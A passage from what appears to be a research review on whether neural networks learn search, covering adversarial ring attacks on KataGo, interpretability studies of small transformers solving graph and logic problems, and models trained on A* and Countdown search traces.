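Go allows a cleaner test of depth. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group without liberties is captured and leaves the board.

In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender extends there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The position then repeats one step further along a diagonal. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the defender loses the group. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker's stones are usually left badly weakened. A ladder may last dozens of moves, but each side has only one sensible move at every step, so reading it requires looking far ahead while comparing almost no alternatives.

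Strong Go programs have struggled with ladders, which beginners learn to read early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program modelled on AlphaZero, as one that often mishandled them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that the problem affects many programs and sometimes persists with thousands of simulated continuations per move. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, avoids it because its developer, David Wu, added a conventional ladder-reading routine and feeds the result to the network.

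Part of the difficulty is the distance information has to travel. Most Go networks are convolutional, and each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, which can connect any two points directly. After training both on a million games by strong human players, they froze the networks and trained a small output stage on each to predict whether the defender of a ladder would escape. On 166,500 new ladders, in half of which the defender escaped, the convolutional network was correct 59.2% of the time and the mixed network 80.0%.

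Both networks trained on the same games, so missing data can't explain the difference. The result suggests that the convolutional layers' limited reach is responsible, but it doesn't show that the better network follows the ladder move by move. That network may only check whether the right kind of stone lies on the diagonal. Both networks also learned from human moves rather than from a search, so the comparison is better evidence of what each design can learn than of how it imitates a search.

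Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the mechanism behind the response to ladder breakers in Leela Zero, whose network learned to predict searches of up to 1,600 steps. A small part of the network controlled this response, and one channel mattered far more than any other. Information spreads slowly between neighbouring points, and the channel's signal appeared about as early as that spread allows. The mechanism looks more like a specialised detector than a simulation that places one stone after another, although how it handles complicated ladders is unclear.

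### Groups that form a ring

Wang and colleagues found a more serious failure by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Amateurs beat the adversary easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

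KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. More search helps, but slowly. Even when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

Unlike with the forgotten puzzles, the search that provides the training targets also fails here. KataGo learns from searches that its own network guides. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it, and the next version trains on visit counts that reflect the same error. Game results could correct the value estimates, but rings are rare in normal play.

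In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu proposes an explanation of the error: the network could count liberties by passing messages along a group. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the east and one from the west. It then sends a count of four to the west and two to the east. In a group that branches like a tree, every message starts at an end, and the totals are correct. In a ring, a message can return to its starting point, where the network would add the same liberties again. A ring with very few liberties would then appear to have many.

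This explanation needs some adjustment because KataGo receives liberty counts as an input. In a comment on Du's post, Wu suggests that the network makes the same mistake with eyes, enclosed empty points that an opponent can't safely fill. A group with two eyes can never be captured, so counting one eye twice would make a doomed ring look permanently safe. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in layer 26 respond very differently to a ring and to an almost identical group with a gap, but this doesn't show what the channels count.

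### Attempts at repair

The simplest explanation is that KataGo had trained on too few positions with rings. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of its training games from such positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also trained KataGo against an adversary for nine rounds, with each learning in turn to beat the other. Finally, they trained a Go program that used a 16-layer transformer instead of a convolutional network. Adversaries trained against each repaired program found new ways to win with rings of stones.

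| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, with extra ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. But the new attacks differed from the old ones mainly in the size and location of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

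Ju and colleagues got a more hopeful result with their mixed network. Starting from 24 positions that already contained rings, the original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. However, they didn't train the adversary against the mixed network, and all the repairs that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against the original adversary.

Limited depth is a poor explanation for the errors with rings. The transformer can connect distant points in a single layer, but it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would succeed. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its opponents never exploit. More data of the right kind might still solve the problem, since the extra positions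 made up less than 1% of KataGo's training games and even the nine rounds covered only a few variants. But the networks didn't transfer what they learned from one ring to another, which suggests that they learned separate corrections for familiar shapes rather than a general method for deciding whether a group is alive.

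## Small networks that learned a different algorithm from their teacher's

KataGo seems to have learned separate corrections for familiar shapes, but some much smaller networks learn general methods. Researchers have recovered several of these methods from transformers trained on graph and logic problems. The transformers are all solution-only models that choose each output in a single forward pass. Their methods are exact or nearly exact within the range of the training problems, but don't resemble A* or the other standard search programs. Some involve no search, and others check every possibility in parallel.

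### Shortest paths from distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes joined by edges. The correct paths came from NetworkX, a Python library that finds them by exploring outward from the endpoints. Each prompt listed the edges in random order, then the source and the target. Transformers with two layers reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, but those with one layer did not learn the task.

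The researchers found no evidence of a textbook method such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the source. Instead, the network seems to give each edge a set of coordinates, so that edges close together in the graph are also close together in this space. The researchers turned the idea into an ordinary program called Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Build the line graph. It has one node for every edge of the original graph, and it connects two of these nodes if the original edges share an endpoint.
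2. Write down the line graph's normalised Laplacian. This is a table with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where i and j are neighbours, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i.
3. Find the table's eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales. Those with the smallest non-zero scale factors, or eigenvalues, change gradually across the graph. Each one supplies a coordinate for every edge.
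4. At the current node, measure the distance from each of its edges to each of the target's edges. Cross the edge with the smallest distance, and repeat until the target is reached.

In a chain of nodes 1–2–3–4–5, with node 2 as the source and node 5 as the target, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector gives the four edges the coordinates 0.577, 0.408, −0.408 and −0.577. At node 2, the edge to node 1 is 1.15 away from the target's only edge, and the edge to node 3 is 0.99 away, so the program moves to node 3. The next edge is 0.17 away, and the program follows it to node 4 and then moves to node 5. The program compares edges by their estimated distance from the target but never represents a path, so it is not internal search.

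The program's accuracy on the test set is 99.32%, almost the same as the network's. The researchers report how many eigenvectors the program needed to succeed on each graph, and one was enough for about 80% of the graphs. If they chose the number by checking the answer, the program used information that the network didn't have.

Other evidence supports their account. In the second layer, some attention heads focus on the current node's edges and others on the target's edges. The distances between edges inside the network correlate at 0.92 with those from the eigenvectors. The network also makes most of its mistakes where many paths are only slightly longer than the shortest, as expected if it uses an approximate measure of distance. If the account is right, a network that represents each edge with fewer than 45 numbers should not have enough room for the whole Laplacian of a 10-node graph,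 which can have 45 edges. A network with 64 numbers per token learned the task and one with 32 did not, although the smaller network could learn graphs with at most 25 edges.

But Cohen and colleagues did not test whether changing an edge's coordinates would make the network take another path. They also averaged the distances over 100 random orderings of each graph, because an edge's token can't receive information from edges later in the prompt. The match may therefore be worse in a single forward pass. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows why testing by intervention matters. In a transformer trained on a different task, the pathways for three inputs stayed mostly separate until the output, and there was little evidence that the network first combined the inputs into one intermediate quantity.

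Gradient descent may explain why training would produce eigenvectors. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that gradient descent tends to align a simple network's representations of a graph with the main eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, even without explicit pressure to do so. The paper conjectures that transformers have a weaker form of this tendency. However, it studies memorised graphs, whereas Cohen and colleagues supplied a new graph in each prompt.

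### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal leaf, a node with nothing below it. The network was given the tree's edges in shuffled order, the root and the goal. Only one path connects any two nodes in a tree, so every correct search program would produce the same label. The trained network wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

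Although the network writes the path from the top down, it works out each step from the bottom up:

1. In the first layer, it copies the upper node of each edge to the token for the lower node. It also copies the goal to the position where it will write its next output.
2. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads down to the last node in the chain and adds that edge's upper node.
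3. When the chain reaches the current node, the network outputs the node just below it.

Suppose the edges run from A to B and C, from B to D and E, and from E to F. If the goal is F, the chain runs back from F through E and B to A, so the first step from A is to B. Working back from the goal involves no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas a search from the top would have to choose between two branches at A and again at B.

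The network has five layers for climbing, so the chain can cover five edges. For longer paths, the network uses positions in the prompt whose contents it doesn't need, such as commas. It builds more chains there, starting from other nodes, and joins chains that overlap. For example, a chain from the goal up to B and another from B up to A together give the whole route between A and the goal. The last two layers also contain a heuristic that raises the probability of any child of the current node that is not a leaf. This helps on long paths, where a leaf near the top is likely to be a dead end.

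Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing mechanism by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only supplies the name of that node, the replacement should make no difference. On paths of up to five edges, the network performed nearly as well as before. Replacing the states at the extra positions had little or no effect on these paths but a large effect on longer ones. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

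### Joining sets of reachable vertices

In a general graph, a node can have more than one parent. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They used directed graphs without cycles, in which edges go only one way and no route returns to its starting point. The training set had 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

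The researchers concluded that the network uses a method they call path merging. The token for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex u at the edge of v's set and joins the two sets:

new set of v = old set of v ∪ old set of u.

The table shows this for a chain of eight edges that runs from vertex 1 to vertex 9.

| After layer | Set stored at vertex 1 | At vertex 3 | At vertex 5 |
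|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

Layer 3 joins vertex 1's set, which reaches vertex 3, to vertex 3's set, which reaches vertex 5, so vertex 1's set now reaches vertex 5. Layer 4 joins this set to vertex 5's, which already reaches vertex 9. The distance covered can double with each layer, so four layers are enough for a path of eight edges. If the start has several neighbours, the network can choose one whose set contains the goal. The method also works in reverse, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it.

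To recover the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and marked those that affected the answer. They then altered the input to find out what information each one depended on. They counted an example as explained only if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path through to the output. The method explained almost all examples for the trained network but not for a random one. They accept that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs.

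The network also did not learn the most efficient version of the algorithm. Many merges joined sets smaller than the largest available, probably because the network had more layers than it needed. This may explain why a network trained on problems that required searching up to 12 steps ahead could also solve those that required 13 or 14, but not longer ones.

If the account is right, path merging is internal search by the definition used for the Sokoban network, because the network represents where several branches lead and uses this to choose between them. But it keeps no frontier, tries the branches in no particular order and never backtracks.

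### Trying every assignment

The fourth case is a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula contains variables that can be true or false, and each of its clauses requires at least one of two conditions to hold. The formula

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

is satisfiable, because making x₀ true and the other two variables false meets both clauses. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, generated formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and labelled them with the solver Z3. Unlike networks that write out a solver's steps, their two-layer transformer gave only a verdict, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It was correct on 99.76% of the test formulas.

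A program can solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the size of the formula by following implications from clause to clause. The clause "x₀ or x₁", for example, means that if either variable is false, the other must be true. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when assuming some variable true forces it to be false and assuming it false forces it to be true.

The network instead tests the possible assignments. Its first layer collects the two conditions of each clause at one token. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one of them makes the network output "satisfiable". Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, few enough for the neurons to cover all at once. Twenty variables would have more than a million. Training did not penalize testing every assignment, and following a chain of implications would have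 taken several sequential steps, which are hard to fit into two layers.

This is exhaustive search. The network evaluates every candidate and doesn't use one result to decide what to try next. The description predicts the network's answer more accurately than the activity of individual neurons. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the pattern predicted by a simple version of their account, the network's answer changed for at most 0.3% of formulas. But that version predicted the wrong pattern for up to 31% of formulas. A more complicated version, in which some assignments can also reduce a neuron's activity, lowered this to 18%. Both versions needed an artificially strong signal from the active neurons. Without it, at least 10% of answers changed.

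### When training produces a shortcut

Other networks of similar size learn rules that work on problems like those in their training but fail on others. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices to decide, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they got almost no graph completely right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, or of two separate groups in which each vertex was connected to all the others in its group.

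One exact method for finding which vertices are connected uses powers of a table A, which has a 1 for every two vertices that share an edge, a 1 for each vertex paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges connects i and j. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its current state together, so a state that covers paths of up to r edges can become one that covers up to 3r. Starting from single edges, L layers can therefore cover paths of up to 3ᴸ edges, or nine edges for a two-layer network.

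Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers, which stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the previous state, can correctly judge every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected vertices. They also proved that, if its weights are not negative, the network must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments, standard two-layer transformers had the same limit, a diameter of nine. A chain of ten vertices has nine edges, so the failing networks had enough layers to solve it.

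The researchers explain the failure by splitting the simplified network's weights into two parts. One part computes powers of A, and the other scores a pair of vertices by their degrees (how many edges each has), without using the paths. This second rule often works in a random graph, where two vertices with many edges are usually connected. But if a graph consists of two separate groups of ten vertices, with every vertex joined to the other nine in its group, the rule wrongly connects the groups because every vertex has a high degree.

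The training data determine which part the network relies on. Suppose two vertices are connected but ten edges apart. Their entry in A⁹ is zero, so a two-layer network can give the correct answer only by strengthening the degree rule. Graphs with separate components weaken the rule, because it predicts false connections between them. Training drives the degree rule toward zero if most training graphs are within the network's range, but strengthens it if too many are beyond that range.

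Ye and colleagues therefore tried removing every graph with a diameter above nine from the training data. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the remaining graphs could also judge the separate chains, and it did better on the fully connected groups. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but networks trained only on easy graphs, well within their range, did not generalise to longer chains.

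Adding layers did not help the original networks, and the limit cannot explain why. Three layers can cover paths of up to 27 edges, and no path in a 20-vertex graph needs more than 19. The need for sufficiently hard problems may explain the result, since most random graphs may have been too easy for the deeper networks.

Saparov and colleagues saw a similar effect. In simple random graphs, choosing the next vertex rarely requires looking more than one or two steps ahead. A network trained on these graphs did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead. The network that learned path merging had trained on a balanced set, with equal numbers of problems at each distance and extra edges that made simple heuristics useless.

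The form of the labels also affects what a network learns. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) examines graphs in which several arms extend from a central start and the target is at the end of one arm. Only the first step requires a choice, which the network could make by tracing the path back from the target. But a network trained to write the whole path receives the correct earlier steps as input, so it can predict every step after the first by following the next edge. Only one token in each example, the first step, then teaches the network to find the right arm. The paper leaves open whether standard language models can learn the task this way.

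### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues found that training became unreliable as the graphs grew, even with the balanced data. They trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each graph size. The share that learned the task after 236 million examples fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. Path merging can in principle cover 128 edges in eight layers, so training seems to have failed to find an algorithm that would have fit in the network.

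Adding parameters didn't solve this. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks sooner reached a stage where learning stalled, but they got past it no faster. Having the networks write out steps, for example by predicting the next vertex in a depth-first search, made the task easier. They still struggled more as graphs grew, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. All of these networks were small transformers, and the researchers don't rule out that much larger ones or a different order of training examples would succeed.

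A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can carry out Dijkstra's algorithm by writing one fewer step than the graph has vertices.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about learning in a two-layer transformer that writes out a depth-first search, including its returns from dead ends. The first layer copies information from the previous token, so that each edge and each earlier move is available at a single position. The second layer has two attention heads. One gives a high score to each child of the current vertex but cancels the score of any child the search has already visited. The other gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from.

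If an unvisited child scores 2 and the previous vertex scores 1, the network moves to an unvisited child whenever there is one and otherwise goes back. When trained on traces, the network learns the teacher's algorithm, but it makes each decision by adding scores, without simulating what lies further along a branch.

The training traces all come from one graph shape, with its vertices renamed in every way. The search visits each child of a central vertex in turn and returns to that vertex after each visit. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training on these traces leads to correct moves on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained network eventually chose the correct move in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs.

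The theorem applies to a network that has much of the solution built in before training. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and parts of the second, and started the remaining weights from a favourable pattern. Saparov and colleagues trained all the weights from random values, which may be why their networks had more trouble with the same kind of search. Earlier theorems, such as the one in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), concern trees, which have no cycles or multiple routes to the same vertex.

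Ma and Sojoudi also show that a transformer with k layers can check before each move whether the target is within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which is five steps for five layers and 129 for ten. This is again a proof that suitable weights exist. They note that large trained models, unlike this exact construction, seem to search approximately and with heuristics.

### From small graphs to chess

Path merging depends on a property that chess lacks. If vertex 5 is reachable from vertex 3, and vertex 9 from vertex 5, then vertex 9 is reachable from vertex 3. A network can therefore work out parts of a route separately and join them later. In chess, each move changes which later moves are possible, and the opponent makes every other move, so joining two good sequences may not produce a good longer one.

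The small networks also have enough room for every intermediate result. Saparov's network has tokens for all the vertices, and Palumbo's has enough neurons for all 32 assignments. Chess has around 810,000 possible sequences of four half-moves, assuming about 30 legal moves per turn, but Leela's network has only 64 tokens. A chess network that looks ahead therefore has to select a few lines, which the graph networks did not have to learn to do.

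Connect Four lies between these extremes, because computers have solved it and can identify the perfect moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found that AlphaZero learned to play it well but not perfectly. AlphaZero agreed with the perfect player in only 33 of 56 sampled positions and made at least one error in each of its 60 complete test games. But it learned from its own games, not from perfect answers, so the result doesn't show what imitating a perfect teacher would achieve.

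Research on arithmetic gives conflicting evidence on whether large networks use the same algorithms as small ones. A well-known small transformer adds numbers by representing them as angles and combining these, like turning the hand of a clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports the same method in three large language models. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the arithmetic accuracy of several language models to many neurons with simple rules, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range. The two accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels of detail, but they imply different behavior on unusual inputs.

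The tree network's mixture of methods is a more plausible guide to how chess networks work than any of the exact algorithms. The tree network computes the answer when the goal is close enough and adds a heuristic when it isn't. Leela's network also combines look-ahead with general preferences, although Sandmann and colleagues found that those preferences can override a solution the network has already reached.

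The connectivity result suggests one reason a chess network would rely on such preferences. Many of Stockfish's evaluations depend on lines too long for the network to follow in one forward pass. On those positions, the network can reduce its loss only by using features of the current board, such as material or king safety, much as the graph networks used degrees. Researchers could test this by training a network only on positions that a short search can settle and checking whether it relies more on look-ahead than one trained on the full mixture.

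## Learning to write out the steps of A* search

Chess networks and the small graph networks have to find each answer in one forward pass. A model trained on search traces instead writes out the search one step at a time, using the steps already written as input for the next. Harder problems take more steps, but each step can stay small.

A log like the one for Lehnert and colleagues' small maze contains the alternatives, their values and the choices between them, so the network only has to predict the next line. The network and its text can therefore carry out a search together even if no single forward pass does.

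### Mazes with and without traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers with 15 million to 175 million parameters on mazes in which 30% to 50% of the cells were walls. In their first experiment, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had one correct log. A response counted as correct only if it matched A*'s output token for token. The trace-trained models' output matched exactly for more than 90% of the test mazes, although the logs ran to thousands of tokens. For a log of 2,000 tokens, a 90% success rate requires about one error per 19,000 tokens.

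Models trained only on solutions wrote about a tenth as much as models trained on traces, and did much worse when they had 100,000 training mazes or fewer. With more data, they matched only the weakest trace-trained model. The test was harsh on them because it counted a path as a mistake if it ran through different cells from A*'s path, even when it was just as short.

The second experiment avoided this problem. A* broke ties at random, each network generated 64 responses per maze, and a maze counted as solved optimally if any response contained a shortest path. The smallest trace-trained model still did better than the largest solution-only model, especially with little training data.

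Su and colleagues later reported exact figures on the same best-of-64 measure for both kinds of model, each with 15 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes.

| Maze size | Solution-only, optimal | Trace-trained, optimal | Average trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 |
| 20 × 20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 |
| 25 × 25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 |

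As the mazes get larger, the trace-trained model's accuracy hardly changes, while its traces become three times as long. This fits Lehnert and colleagues' explanation that writing a trace lets the network compute more on problems that require it. A solution-only model has to learn direct connections between the walls and the path, and some of those connections hold only by coincidence in the training data.

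Counting the best of 64 responses may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of model. On the largest mazes, the solution-only model found an average of 1.9 different correct paths per maze and the trace-trained model found 7.6, so the solution-only model may have produced many repeats. But the trace-trained models were also ahead in the first experiment, where variety could not raise the score.

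### A smaller advantage in Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues used Sokoban levels on 7-by-7 grids with two boxes. Some of A*'s logs were too long for their hardware, so the researchers left out puzzles whose logs exceeded 10,000 tokens. This probably removed the hardest puzzles. The table shows the results on 200 new puzzles, again counting the best of 64 responses. Searchformer is a trace-trained model after further training on its own shortest traces.

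| Model | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45M | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trace-trained | 45M | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 45M | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 45M | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 45M | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution-only | 175M | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Trace-trained | 175M | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | 757M | 96.5% | 92.2% |

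A trace-trained model with 175 million parameters found a shortest plan slightly more often than a solution-only model more than four times its size. The difference is one percentage point, or two puzzles in 200, which is about the same size as the standard errors of the two figures (1.0 and 1.2 points). The comparison between models of equal size is more convincing, because the trace-trained models led by three to four points. Traces mainly helped models find the shortest plan. If longer plans also count, the solution-only model with 175 million parameters solved just as many puzzles as the trace-trained model of the same size.

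### Training on the shortest successful search

Imitating A* perfectly would produce logs as long as A*'s own. To shorten them, Lehnert and colleagues used a procedure they call search dynamics bootstrapping:

1. Train a network on the logs of an A* that breaks ties at random, so that the network can write different logs for the same puzzle.
2. For every training puzzle, sample 32 responses, each with a trace and a plan.
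3. Discard the responses that don't end in an optimal plan, and find the shortest of the rest.
4. If that response is shorter than the puzzle's original log, use it as the new training example. Otherwise keep the original.
5. Train the network for another 10,000 steps on the new dataset, and repeat from step 2.

The procedure resembles expert iteration, except that the examples improve between rounds only through selection among the network's own outputs, not through a search program. With 100,000 training puzzles, the network must generate 3.2 million responses each round.

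After three rounds, the traces that ended in optimal plans were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The share of puzzles solved optimally also rose from 90.8% to 93.7%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer no longer imitates A* and has discovered a way to solve the puzzles in fewer steps.

### A better search or a learned shortcut

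Whether a shorter log means a better search depends on what the network leaves out. A* is guaranteed to find a shortest path if its heuristic h is consistent, which means that

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

for every state n and each next state n′, where c is the cost of the step between them. The estimate can then never fall by more than the cost of the step. Let C* be the cost of the best solution. As *A Survey of Parallel A* (2017) explains, A* explores every state whose sum of cost and estimate is below C*. Any other algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information has to explore these states too, because one of them might lead to a shorter path.

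Among states whose sum is exactly C*, A* has to explore only enough to complete one shortest path, and the number it explores depends on how it breaks ties. In the small maze, the cells (1,1) and (1,0) were both on the frontier with a sum of 3. A* closed (1,0), which was the goal, and stopped. If it had closed (1,1) first, the log would have been longer and the path would have been no better. *Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026) proves that, when the estimates along the rest of a shortest path are exact, the best tie-breaking rule is to choose the state with the smallest estimated distance to the goal.

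Bootstrapping could teach a network to break ties well. The 32 responses differ partly in how they randomly break ties, and the shortest tends to be the one that happened to choose best. A network trained on many of these shortest responses may learn to predict which choices shorten the search. This would save steps without giving up A*'s guarantee of an optimal solution.

The network might also skip states whose sum is below C*. It would then lose the guarantee unless it had better information than A*'s heuristic. In Sokoban, the heuristic adds up the distances between the boxes and their docks, but leaves out the distance the worker has to walk and doesn't account for boxes stuck in corners. A network that detected stuck boxes would have better information, and could safely skip many states that A* explores. But nobody has shown that Searchformer skips only states that are safe to skip.

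A third possibility is that the network leaves lines out of the log without searching less. Lehnert and colleagues measured search length in tokens, so a log with missing lines would count as a shorter search. Su and colleagues describe Searchformer's traces as sketches of the search process, which suggests that some of the reduction comes from omissions. The original evaluation checked only the final plan, so it can't distinguish the three explanations.

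The size of the reduction also depends on how it is measured. Lehnert and colleagues included only responses that ended in an optimal plan. Su and colleagues averaged over all responses and found a mean of 3,600 tokens for a trace-trained model, 3,785 after one round of bootstrapping and 3,283 after three, a reduction of 9%. They measured the reduction against the trace-trained model, while Lehnert and colleagues compared Searchformer with A* itself.

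Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the idea that a transformer can become "more optimal" than A* by writing shorter traces, since A* is provably optimal for graph search. They see this as one example of the wider mistake of treating the tokens a network writes before its answer as the execution of an algorithm. Lehnert and colleagues' main claim is narrower, because they compare Searchformer only with the A* program that supplied its training data.

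Even so, Searchformer doesn't guarantee a shortest plan, as A* does. A* found a shortest plan for every test puzzle, since the dataset included only puzzles that A* could solve. Searchformer missed the shortest plan in 6.3% of them after 64 attempts, which together require far more text than one complete A* log. When it does find a shortest plan, its output doesn't prove that no shorter one exists.

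### Learning from searches that fail

A* always reaches the goal in these datasets, so its logs contain detours but no failures. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to imitate much less reliable search algorithms. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target.

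*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in the same format, in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must all be used to reach 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10, but 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 both miss the target. It returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1 with the remaining 5. Finally it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and adding the remaining 5 gives 10. A trace contains all of these attempts, not just the last two sums that make up the solution.

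Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers per puzzle and wrote 12 search programs. Two were depth-first searches and ten were breadth-first searches that kept only the best one to five options at each step. The programs scored each option by how close the sum of the remaining numbers was to the target or to one of the target's factors. These rules often discarded the right option, and only 57% of the 500,000 training traces reached the target.

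A network with 250 million parameters trained on these traces solved 51.3% of new puzzles. The same network trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 puzzles solved only 25.7%. Examples of recovering from a wrong choice were thus more useful than a larger number of correct answers. The network trained on traces was slightly less accurate than the average of the search algorithms it imitated, but it also had to do the arithmetic, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

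Unlike Lehnert and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues left the heuristic values out of the traces, so the network had to determine within a forward pass which option to try next. Its searches did not closely match those of any one program, partly because the training traces came from all 12 programs without naming the one that produced each trace. The share of states in common ranged from 0.27 with a breadth-first program to 0.57 with a depth-first program. The training data for *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), by contrast, has a separate log for each of five strategies, including A* and dead-end filling, for each of 7.2 million mazes. A component selects which of the network's layers to run based on a description of the strategy.

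Gandhi and colleagues then trained the network on its own successful searches, which improved its accuracy by about five percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches added about six. The improved networks solved around 36% of a set of puzzles that the original training trace had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve.

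The second figure shows that a network can do better than its teachers, but these teachers were deliberately weak. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of four operations. The next step has three pairs and the last has one, so there are at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. A program that tried them all would solve every puzzle in both sets.

A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), uses known solutions to repair failed searches. It replaces one option in the trace with a correct intermediate step, deletes everything after it and lets the network continue from there. If the network misses the next correct step, the procedure inserts that one too. The resulting traces still contain exploration, but they lead to the target.

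### Training on incomplete traces

Su and colleagues randomly removed parts of the A* logs when training Dualformer. Each time a maze came up, the network received the full log with 45% probability, one of three partly reduced logs with 50% probability in total, and only the path with 5% probability. After training, a user can supply "plan" as the first token of the response to get the path immediately, or "create" to get a trace first.

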